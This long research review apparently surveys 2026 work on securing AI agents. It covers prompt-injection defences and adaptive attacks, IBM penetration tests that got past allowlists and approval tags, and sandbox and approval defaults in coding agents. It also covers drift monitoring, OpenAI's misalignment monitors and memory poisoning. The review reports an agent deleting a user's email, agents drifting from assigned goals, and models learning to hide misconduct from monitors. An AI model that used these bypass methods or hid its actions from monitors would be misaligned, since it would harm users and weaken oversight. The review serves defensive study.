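The two research groups whose work is closest to this question appear to disagree. Narisetty and colleagues, writing in June 2026 about defences that enforce rules outside the model, state that "retrofit is not the open problem" and that what is missing is testing against adaptive attackers. Li and colleagues found that 79% of the recent papers they surveyed concern defences, and concluded that "almost none of them are readily deployable in practice".

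Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "deployable". Narisetty and colleagues mean that a developer can attach the defence to an existing agent. They cite Progent's server, which sits between an agent and its tools, and FORGE, which checks actions against rules written in a logic language. Li and colleagues mean that the agent stays both secure and useful once the defence is running, so Progent can be deployable in the first sense but not the second.

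Even in its narrower meaning, the claim is too broad. Narisetty and colleagues compare seven systems and list only Progent and FORGE as fully suitable for existing agents. CaMeL and FIDES require a developer to rewrite the agent or adopt a new planner. The paper's conclusion also lists deployability as an unsolved problem, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it has been solved.

| Claim | Narisetty and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Do they conflict? |
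|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can add some rule-based defences without rewriting an agent | Yes | Do not dispute it | No |
| These defences can greatly reduce utility | Found this in their own test | Found larger losses | No |
| Existing tests use attacks that are too weak | Yes | Accept this about their own benchmark | No |
| Testing, rather than deployment, is the main gap | Yes | No, nearly all defences are far from ready | Yes |

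The two groups still disagree about priorities. Li and colleagues have the stronger case on the evidence from AgentDyn, because a team has little reason to test a defence against expert attackers if the agent no longer does its job. Both groups have some stake in the subject. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools that use rule-based enforcement. Some of the AgentDyn researchers developed DRIFT and PIGuard, though both defences perform poorly on their benchmark.

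### Adaptive attacks on rule-based defences

Narisetty and colleagues did run a small adaptive test of their own. They gave Progent to an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo categories. The adaptive attack was aimed at the language model that writes Progent's rules, which is the part an attacker can hope to persuade. The averages over three runs were:

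| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent resisted the adaptive attack, but the test was easy. The attack succeeded less often than the standard one, perhaps because its wording was meant to reassure the model that writes the rules and so was less effective at directing the agent. In office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a defence, which lowers all the average success rates. The researchers tried only one adaptive template and did not test attacks that use only actions the rules already allow. They say the result is consistent with fixed rules being harder to defeat than filters, but does not prove it.

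Progent also needed about fifteen times as many language model calls per task, to write and update its rules. In its inventors' own tests, it lost little utility on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The larger loss here may be due to the small model, which both wrote the rules and ran the agent.

A larger adaptive test, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), has since filled part of the gap. It tested ten defences against an automated attacker that is told only how often its injections succeed and has six rounds to improve them. This attacker is much weaker than those in *The Attacker Moves Second* and closer to what an outsider could do to a deployed agent. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, it raised the attack success rate from zero to 28.0% against PIGuard, and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which relies partly on a model's judgement. Against Progent, the rate reached 7.7%. CaMeL was the most effective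 defence overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

Ma and colleagues then repeated the test on AgentDyn's tasks, leaving out CaMeL because of the policies it would have needed. The attacker again had little success against Progent, but utility fell below 7% for both models tested, from 46.7% and 36.7% without a defence. These results support parts of both positions, since fixed rules withstood this adaptive attacker better than filters did, but Progent was still of little use on open-ended work.

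One defence, ROPE, did well on both tests. It records where each sensitive value in a tool call came from and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content rather than the user. It reduced utility by at most seven points on AgentDojo and avoided the large losses on AgentDyn. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also developed ROPE, so the result needs confirmation from another group.

The same study suggests that attacks succeed more often when the user's request lets outside content decide what the agent does. The researchers sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the request left open. Some requests gave every detail, such as a new address to enter, while others told the agent to follow outside content, such as a to-do list at a certain web address. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the automated attacker succeeded in 17.3% of cases with fully detailed requests and 54.2% of cases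 where the content decided what to do. The second figure comes from only 24 cases across four tasks, and the daily-life tasks in AgentDyn did not show the pattern. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that when a user asks an agent to do whatever a document says, an attacker's text can pass as part of the document and need not look like an order to the agent. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attacker's success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request on AgentDojo. Progent and DRIFT did so partly by limiting the agent to reading on many of the open-ended tasks, which would also stop it from doing what the to-do list asked.

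## Sandboxes, allowlists and user approval: two penetration tests by IBM Research

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex rely heavily on sandboxes, user approval and allowlists of commands that may run without further checks. All three are much older than LLMs, and developers can add them without labelling data or fixing the agent's plan in advance.

### Where each control acts

For example, when a coding agent needs to run a project's tests, the model writes a command and the framework compares it with the allowlist. The command runs if it is on the list; otherwise, the framework can refuse it or show it to the user for approval. The sandbox takes effect only once the command is running, when the operating system blocks any attempt to write outside the project folder or contact a forbidden website.

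Allowlists and approvals depend on what a command appears to do. A script named "run tests" could contain anything, and few users would open it to check. A sandbox would still limit what the script and every program it starts can do.

A sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, as Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any password or key it can read. Without file limits, it could alter the system to gain network access. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the working folder by default, but they can read most of the computer, so keeping private files private depends heavily on the network limits.

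### A GitHub assistant whose users had "consented"

IBM's security researchers tested two proprietary agent products in 2025 and published the results in May 2026 in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), without naming either product. The first was an assistant that diagnoses problems reported on GitHub. When a project's owner adds a special tag to an issue, several agents read the issue and a copy of the code, and the assistant posts the best diagnosis as a comment. If the owner has enabled editing, other agents then write a fix for the owner to review.

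Anyone who can open an issue can give these agents text to read. When an issue described an error that didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the description as correct, so an attacker could invent an error and steer the assistant towards a harmful fix. The assistant also gave detailed replies when an attack failed, so attackers could practise on their own projects first.

The development team had relied on the owner's tag as approval. It told IBM that users who tagged an issue were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But owners added the tag before the agents had chosen any actions, so they had nothing specific to judge. The testers also showed that an issue could contain instructions that the agents would read but the owner would not see, so even a careful owner could set off an attack.

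The second protection was an allowlist for terminal commands. The team had started with the commands that agents used most in benchmark tests, removed those it considered dangerous, and banned some options of the others. The team learned from the tests which commands agents needed, but not everything those commands could do, and some had little-known features that could start other programs. The filter also skipped its list of forbidden commands once it had found a permitted one, so an attacker could get a forbidden command through by combining it with a permitted one. The testers were able to run any code on the server.

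The assistant ran on cloud infrastructure that had previously hosted ordinary applications, and the team assumed its existing security was good enough. The monitoring system did not flag the attack because the agent's commands came from a trusted internal service. The testers connected the server to a machine of their own and reached stored copies of other projects that used the assistant. Blocking unknown outgoing connections would have made the later steps much harder, though it would not have prevented the prompt injection.

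### A platform that left security to its users

The second product let customers build chatbot agents from ready-made tools and publish them at a public web address. Two of the tools could run Python code on the company's servers. The team saw the platform as a place to experiment and set few restrictions, expecting customers to add safeguards before using an agent in production. Those safeguards might have protected a customer's agent, but customers could not secure the servers it ran on.

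When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the server, the model output a warning that the code might be unsafe, but still wrote and ran it. A debugging feature also let users run their own code without going through the model, so a more cautious model would not have prevented this.

Once inside, the testers found that the server's container (an isolated package for running software) could contact any outside address. The container held security certificates and details of internal services. Some of its storage persisted between sessions, which could have exposed one customer's files to another.

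Eykholt and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies' teams but do not say which ones the teams fixed. Two products are too few to show how common such failures are, but the tests show that a company can truthfully list approval, command filtering and monitoring among its protections and outsiders can still take over its agent.

The paper recommends sandboxes, access rules that depend on the task and the user, checks on inputs and outputs, and better logs. Both products' logs sometimes omitted what the agent had read, decided or done. OpenAI (2026) says its logs for internal use of Codex link a security alert to the user's original request, the agent's tool calls and any approvals. It also keeps the sandbox on through settings that employees cannot override.

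### OpenClaw's many controls

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code and design as of February 2026. OpenClaw is the open-source assistant that deleted Summer Yue's email. Eight of the 14 components they list have some form of allowlist, which limits, for example, who may message the agent or which tools it may use. Several can run in a container. OpenClaw's developers had also cited formal verification, a mathematical check of a design, for six components, but they had withdrawn the material, so nobody could assess it.

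These controls are hard to set correctly. Users can write rules for the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and complicated precedence rules determine which setting applies. An automated audit can find settings known to be dangerous, but it cannot detect when a valid rule permits something the user meant to forbid.

The main session, in which the owner talks to the agent, ran outside the sandbox by default and usually had all the owner's permissions on the computer. It could also change OpenClaw's own code and settings. In theory, an injected instruction could make the agent switch off its protections first. Eykholt and colleagues attribute this to giving an agent the power to act as the user, and say a software patch would not remove the problem.

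These defaults had changed little by the summer. According to OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation, sandboxing was off by default for every session. Documentation from May shows that OpenClaw also ran commands on the owner's computer without asking, unless the owner had tightened the settings. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends a stricter setting for coding agents, in which an automatic reviewer checks any command not on the allowlist.

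Turning on the sandbox takes work. Its standard container has no network access, so installing additional software fails, and it lacks Node, a program that some of OpenClaw's add-ons need. Users then have to build a different container or loosen the restrictions.

### Different defaults in Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI and Anthropic have made different choices about which control comes first. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that is on by default when Codex runs on a user's computer. Codex can edit files and run commands in the current project, but it must ask before writing elsewhere or using the network. Some files inside the project, including Codex's own settings, are read-only. In the cloud version, Codex works in a container without internet access by default, and OpenAI removes stored passwords before the agent starts. The second product IBM tested had neither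 a network limit nor a clean container.

Claude Code's sandbox is optional. If it cannot start, for example because a Linux user has not installed the required software, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the command without the sandbox. Administrators can make the command fail instead.

Claude Code used to rely mainly on the user's approval. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing this default with auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic's November documentation, new interactive sessions in the terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations with special settings for health data. Adversa AI scored Claude Code in June, before this change.

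| Agent | Sandbox by default | Check by default |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a user's computer | On | User approves actions that go beyond the sandbox |
| Claude Code, interactive sessions | Off | A model reviews actions that could do harm |
| OpenClaw | Off | None for commands on the owner's computer |

Codex has a similar reviewer, called Auto-review, but users have to choose it. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, still recommended user approval for most tasks in September 2026. However, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI retired a policy under which Codex asked users about every command that could change something, even when the sandbox already restricted the command.

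### How often people catch a dangerous command

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article reported 93%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the figure alone is weak evidence. Most requests are harmless, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which examines every request it receives, approves about 99%.

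A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

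Adding human review to the automatic check would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers caught just six commands that auto mode had allowed. But the testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, since a mistake in the artificial environment could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic also had an interest in a result that favoured its new default. The fall over the course of a session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, which stayed the same throughout, and fits the usual account of approval fatigue.

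Users also avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which in effect allows almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI. One user's settings always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

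These rules repeat the mistake in the GitHub assistant's allowlist, because they allow a program that can run other programs. IBM's team found the mistake in a professional product, but ordinary users are making it too, usually to stop the interruptions. Auto mode ignores such rules while active.

### What developers check instead

Interviews with 17 experienced developers suggest that approving individual actions is only a small part of how people supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also set limits before the agent starts, work out a plan with it, watch it run, and review the finished code. They looked for efficient ways to do this, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and all used agents regularly, so less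 experienced people may supervise agents differently.

In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents and 3% of requests for individual permissions, which is consistent with the idea that people pay more attention to plans. Some of those rejected plans presumably concern style or priorities rather than safety. The agent also may not follow a good plan, although some developers in the interviews assumed that it would.

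Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the problem gets worse with experience. People who hand more work to an agent lose touch with the details and may lose the skills they need to notice a mistake. The paper draws on decades of research into automation, but evidence on AI agents is thin, and much of what it cites about developers comes from the same 17 interviews. They recommend interfaces that slow users down at important moments and rotas that give reviewers a rest. A team that adopted agents to save time may be reluctant to accept either.

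### Replacing the user with a second model

Automatic review reduces fatigue by sending fewer decisions to the user. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox. Under the older system, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. Auto-review approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three.

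Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. An attacker's web page therefore never reaches the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence the classifier's decision on a risky step. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check examines what the first flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. This made long tasks practical, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

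In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as destructive but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as permission for it. The GitHub assistant's developers had made a similar error when they treated a tag as consent to everything.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier, after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it and suggested improvements. Its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded without any permission checks, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited more from Codex's protections, with successful attacks falling from 19.03% with full access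 to 5.83% with Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the test doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the reviewer.

Neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could sometimes mislead Auto-review into approving a command, and Auto-review never examines actions inside the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. *Permission modes*, from the data company Snowflake, gives similar advice about the classifier in its coding agent, CoCo, which doesn't put local code in a sandbox. In all three products, a model's judgement has replaced a person's, so the weaknesses of injection filters under adaptive attack are relevant here too.

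### Why these controls spread and what they miss

Operating systems already contain most of what a sandbox needs. Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, so Anthropic and OpenAI didn't have to solve prompt injection first. Sandboxes also suit coding, because most of the work happens in one folder. If about 93% of actions fit inside the sandbox, as in OpenAI's example, the agent can do most of its job without asking for approval. CaMeL and FIDES, by contrast, require someone to decide how every tool's data may be used before the agent can do anything useful.

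Approval prompts are even easier to add, because the user decides each time and the developer doesn't have to define which actions are safe. This probably helps explain why prompts are common despite the evidence that people read them poorly. Prompts also move responsibility to the user, as the GitHub assistant's team openly did. Eykholt and colleagues argue that most developers and users lack the expertise for such decisions, and want researchers to supply hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call. Anthropic has taken a step in that direction by publishing its sandbox software as open source.

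Even a well-configured sandbox leaves an agent several ways to do harm. The sandbox usually has to allow some websites, and Anthropic warns that an agent could leak data through a broad site such as GitHub. The agent can also damage or sabotage the project it is working on, because it needs permission to change those files. In Claude Code, the optional sandbox covers only terminal commands. Anthropic notes that the built-in file tools and connections to outside services run directly on the user's computer unless the user puts the whole program in a container. Information-flow control can catch some leaks to permitted destinations, but approval fatigue is again a problem when a person has to review the actions it blocks.

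An office assistant benefits less from these defences than a coding agent does, because its most dangerous actions are part of its job. A sandbox around OpenClaw would not have saved Summer Yue's email, since the agent needed access to her mailbox. An approval step in the framework's code would have stopped the first deletion, but having to approve each deletion in a large inbox would soon have worn her out. Approving the full list of deletions at once would have been more manageable, and closer to reviewing the plans that Claude Code users appear to read with some care.

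## Monitoring agents for drift

A sandbox or an approval prompt checks one action at a time, so an agent can pass every check while its behaviour slowly changes. For example, the office assistant might answer a few more strangers each week without asking, even though no single reply breaks a rule. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI met the same problem with agents that work for hours or days, and built a monitor that examines the whole run.

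### Three meanings of drift

Researchers use "drift" for at least three problems, one of which is departure from the assigned goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike and colleagues measured this with an agent that managed a simulated investment fund. They gave it a goal, such as cutting the emissions of the companies it invested in, and then sent it news and emails that favoured profit. The drift score compares the agent's behaviour under this pressure with a baseline run without it. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A separate score covers failure to act, such as keeping shares that the agent should have sold.

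Under pressure, agents scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when their goal was emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. A more forceful instruction lowered the scores of all four models. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones keep to their goals better.

The second problem is that the agent's performance degrades over a long interaction. As its history grows, the agent becomes less accurate, repeats itself or chooses tools badly, even though nobody is pushing it towards another goal.

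The third kind of drift occurs when a developer replaces the model or edits the prompt. It is sudden and its date is known, so a team can check for it before release by giving the old and new versions the same tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes such a test, in which different models continue the same real conversations, with identifying details removed. For agents, another model simulates the tools, using recorded tool results and a snapshot of the code. If the simulation is inconsistent, the agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

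*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses "drift" for facts that become distorted in stored memory. These distortions and rules lost in compaction need different remedies.

### How a drift monitor works

A monitor for the office assistant would need five things:

1. A baseline, which is a record of how the assistant behaved during a period when the team was satisfied with it.
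2. Measures, such as how often it uses each tool, whether its actions agree with its instructions, and whether it answers similar questions consistently.
3. A moving window, such as the latest 50 tasks, so that one odd task has little effect.
4. A threshold, which is the difference from the baseline that sets off an alarm.
5. A response, such as alerting someone, pausing the assistant or restarting it with an empty context.

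Some measures of drift take much more work than others. A short program can count tool calls, but a person or another model has to judge whether an action agrees with an instruction such as "be tactful".

The choice of threshold involves a trade between late detection and false alarms. Suppose the assistant handles 50 tasks a day and, when it works properly, writes to someone outside the company in 10% of them. Then its behaviour changes and the share doubles to 20%. The daily average rises from 5 tasks to 10, but both counts vary by chance. If tasks are independent, the binomial distribution gives these results:

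| Alarm when the daily count is | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 8 days | 1.2 days |
| 10 or more | 41 days | 1.8 days |
| 12 or more | 311 days | 3.5 days |
| 8 or more on three days in a row | about 620 days | 4.6 days |

Any of these rules would catch the doubling within a week on average. Gradual drift starts with smaller changes, which are much harder to detect. If the share rose only from 10% to 12%, the rule of 12 or more would take 74 days on average to raise an alarm, or about 3,700 tasks. The rule of 10 or more would take 14 days. A longer window would distinguish small changes from chance more reliably, but the team would have to wait for it to fill.

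### Rath's Agent Stability Index

The most detailed proposal for such a monitor comes from Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, a paper about systems in which several agents share the work. Rath distinguishes semantic drift, in which the output moves away from the original intent, from coordination drift, in which the agents stop working well together, and behavioural drift, in which an agent adopts strategies it did not use at first. The Agent Stability Index (ASI) combines twelve measures in four groups:

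| Group | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs, stability of reasoning, accuracy of stated confidence |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agent chooses, in what order and with what parameters |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages needed to hand over a task, whether agents keep to their roles |
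| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, how often people have to intervene |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index is the weighted sum of the group averages:

ASI = 0.30R + 0.25T + 0.25C + 0.20B

Rath uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline, then computes the index over moving windows of 50 interactions. Rath reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

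A single index makes alarms simple, but serious changes can go unnoticed. If an agent's tool use no longer resembled the baseline at all (T = 0) and everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 0.75, which is too high to trigger an alarm. Tool parameters make up a third of one group, so if an assistant began sending every invoice to the wrong address, its index could fall by as little as 0.08. A team would do better to set separate thresholds for the measures it cares about most.

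Rath proposes three remedies:

- Episodic memory consolidation summarises the last 100 interactions every 50 turns and removes what no longer seems relevant.
- Drift-aware routing sends work to the more stable agents and restarts the ones that drift.
- Adaptive behavioural anchoring adds examples of the agent's early work to its prompt, and adds more of them as drift increases.

The three methods reportedly reduced drift by 51.9%, 63.0% and 70.4% respectively, and by 81.5% when combined. The combination needed 23% more computation and lengthened the median task by 9%.

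Rath's numbers all come from simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, and imitated the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude models. Drift first became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. The paper's discussion of limitations could mislead readers because it mentions data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of 18 months. The methods section describes simulated workflows that represent periods of up to 18 months, and only 289 of the 847 were financial.

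The results therefore depend on Rath's assumptions about how agents drift and respond to the remedies. A company cannot use them to estimate how often its own agents will drift. The first remedy is a form of compaction, so it may also delete rules, as in Chen's tests, and Rath's figures do not account for this risk. In January 2026 Rath promised to release the code on publication, so at that point the index had not reached even the first level of adoption.

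### Evidence that drift levels off

In Rath's simulation, drift sped up over time, with the index falling by 0.08 per 50 interactions at the start and by 0.19 per 50 after 300 interactions. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) ran real models and found that drift instead settled at a roughly constant level.

They compared each test model with GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and a statement of the original goal. At each turn t, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two models' predictions are:

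D(t) = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

Here q(y) is the probability the test model gives to a possible next token y, and p(y) is the probability GPT-4.1 gives to it. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. Dongre and colleagues then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

When b is negative, divergence tends to move toward −a/b, whether from above or below. For Llama 3.1 8B this level was 20.4. Reminding the model of its goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered it to 17.6, and a separate judge model also scored the answers higher. The effect sometimes wore off in later turns. Such reminders are the same easy measure as repeating an agent's base instructions, so this is modest evidence for doing that.

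The fitted line is weaker evidence than it may seem, because random variation alone can produce a negative slope: an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one. The measured divergences support the claim more directly, since they stayed within a fairly narrow band. But one task lasted only eight turns, and in the other the test models played customers talking to an agent, not the agent. Divergence that stays stable for ten turns might not stay stable for several hundred. Stable divergence is also not necessarily good, because a model can settle far from its instructions.

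Rath's results cover long interactions but come from simulated agents, while Dongre and colleagues used real models in short conversations. *Technical Report* offers some evidence on real agents over longer runs. Its best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, although all the agents drifted to some extent. Long runs do not always lead to severe drift, so a team would have to measure its own agents to find out how much they drift.

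### Tracing tools and monitors

Companies can buy or build tracing tools that record an agent's model calls, the text in its context, the documents it retrieved and the tools it used. Engineers can search these traces for the cause after something goes wrong, though a company may have complete traces that nobody is looking at. A drift monitor needs much of the same data, but it also checks whether the agent's behaviour has changed and starts a response if it has.

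*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) compares tracing with two kinds of monitor. Rule checks catch breaches of the developer's written rules but miss changes that nobody expected. Monitors that compare an agent's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour can catch some of these changes, but they need examples of healthy behaviour and may fail on work unlike those examples.

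Hafez and colleagues propose a measure that needs no examples of healthy behaviour. It estimates how much each message helps predict the next one, so it might reveal that part of a system has stopped passing on information. When they replaced messages with others from the same conversation, the measure fell by 87% to 92%. But they did not test it on a drifting system, and they report no alarm threshold, false-alarm rate or detection delay. It could become part of a monitor, but a team could not yet rely on it to detect drift.

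A monitor also cannot compare actions that nobody recorded, and the logs of both products that IBM tested had such gaps.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI runs the best-documented monitoring system for agents in actual use. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the purpose is to find misaligned or unauthorised behaviour early enough for people to intervene. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes four layers, which use more computing power as suspicion grows:

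1. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity and flag anything that might be a problem. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of what they don't flag.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can search the agent's earlier contexts and run code in isolation.
4. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other outside evidence before alerting a person.

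Internal traffic from the coding agent Codex skips the first layer. The reviewer model examines it at the end of each turn and whenever the framework compacts the context.

This system mainly addresses departure from the assigned goal. The reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It does not compare the agent statistically with its earlier behaviour, so it would probably not flag an agent that gradually became slower or less accurate. During training, OpenAI comes closer to such a comparison by tracking how often the monitors raise flags as a model learns and looking for new or worsening behaviour.

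Coverage and response vary by setting. Diario TI's *OpenAI* gives the position in October 2026:

| Setting | What OpenAI monitors | Urgent alerts to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Training by reinforcement learning | Every run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | At any hour for frontier training |
| Internal use of Codex | All traffic | Off |
| Customers' use of the models with the greatest cyber capabilities | Use with tools, with some exceptions | No routine review by OpenAI staff |

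According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings by November, including all internal deployments that use tools. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) tested the version of the internal monitoring system in use up to 21 July and found several weaknesses.

The monitor can stop a customer's API request and alert the customer's security team. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that the monitor runs while the agent acts, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor stops the request.

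During training, OpenAI also leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor raises a flag. Penalising a model for reasoning that reveals misconduct might teach it to hide the misconduct instead of giving it up, an effect OpenAI has observed.

Meta's experimental AlignmentCheck has a similar purpose. Neither company's system is the kind of monitor Rath proposes, which has a recorded baseline and a stability score.

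### Barriers to wider use

A team that wants to build a baseline monitor has no standard baseline to copy. Researchers and companies have used very different ones:

| Source | Baseline |
|---|---|
| *Technical Report* | The same agent in a run without pressure |
| Rath | The agent's first 20 interactions |
| Dongre and colleagues | GPT-4.1 with the same conversation and goal |
| OpenAI, for comparing models | A fixed set of real conversations |

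Each has a weakness outside the laboratory. A company cannot easily repeat a week of real work without the pressures that arose in it, and a second model may be wrong. An agent's first interactions are a useful baseline only if the agent starts well, and it may not. *Inherited Goal Drift* reports that recent models often continued the drift in a weaker agent's work. If the office assistant took over a task and did the same, its baseline would already include the drift, and a monitor would detect no change.

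Legitimate change can also look like drift. If the sales team asked the assistant to contact twice as many clients at the end of a quarter, every rule in the numerical example would eventually raise an alarm. OpenAI reports a similar difficulty in its own monitoring, where changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models. A team could compare only similar tasks, but each window would take longer to fill. It could also update the baseline regularly, but the baseline would absorb slow drift.

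Someone has to investigate each alarm. A company with 200 office assistants like the one in the example would get about 24 false alarms a day at a threshold of 8, and about 5 at a threshold of 10. Even OpenAI gets too many false alarms to keep urgent alerts on around the clock for all its work. Outside frontier training, it limits these alerts to working hours or, for internal Codex traffic, turns them off.

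Investigation can also conflict with privacy, because it requires reading traces, and an office assistant's traces contain employees' messages, clients' details and perhaps salary data. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI adapted its monitoring service for customers to privacy requirements and does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own reviewers. The customer then has to investigate, and may have less experience of such failures than OpenAI. Diario TI notes that the monitor may also have less context where OpenAI has promised a customer that it will retain no data.

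Finally, teams are reluctant to stop an agent that may be working properly. The monitor that OpenAI built for long runs can pause a session, and the user can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. The API offers no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped, so a customer there can lose work in progress to a false alarm. Sending an alert without pausing avoids that loss, but the agent continues until someone responds. OpenAI is developing a compromise for its internal systems that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. That delay might be acceptable for slow drift, but an agent that was deleting email, as OpenClaw did, could do a lot of damage in that time.

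## Memory resets and other controls on what an agent remembers

Restarting a drifting agent clears its context but not its persistent memory. If the problem comes from that memory, someone has to reset or repair it.

### How an entry gets into memory and comes back

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* describes how Memory Bank, a service developers can attach to their agents, usually works. A language model reads the record of a session and extracts facts that seem worth keeping. It then merges them with the existing entries, and may rewrite or delete older ones. In a later session, the agent retrieves either everything about the user or only the entries most similar to the current request, and the framework can add the retrieved entries to the context.

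Each step can make a false statement look more reliable. When the office assistant saves the false accounts address from the attacker's email, extraction may drop the source. Merging may then overwrite the correct address, the only entry that contradicted the false one. In later sessions the false address looks like company knowledge. Memory therefore lets the email misdirect all later invoices instead of just one.

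### One poisoned result and the tasks that follow

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how far one such entry can reach. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, joined tasks from AgentDojo into 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions, each in a single area such as banking or office work. In the first session they added an attacker's instruction to one tool result, and they did not intervene again. Every later session began with an empty context, so the attack could return only through memory. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five open-source memory systems:

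| Memory system | Runs in which memory stored the attack | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded | Runs with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

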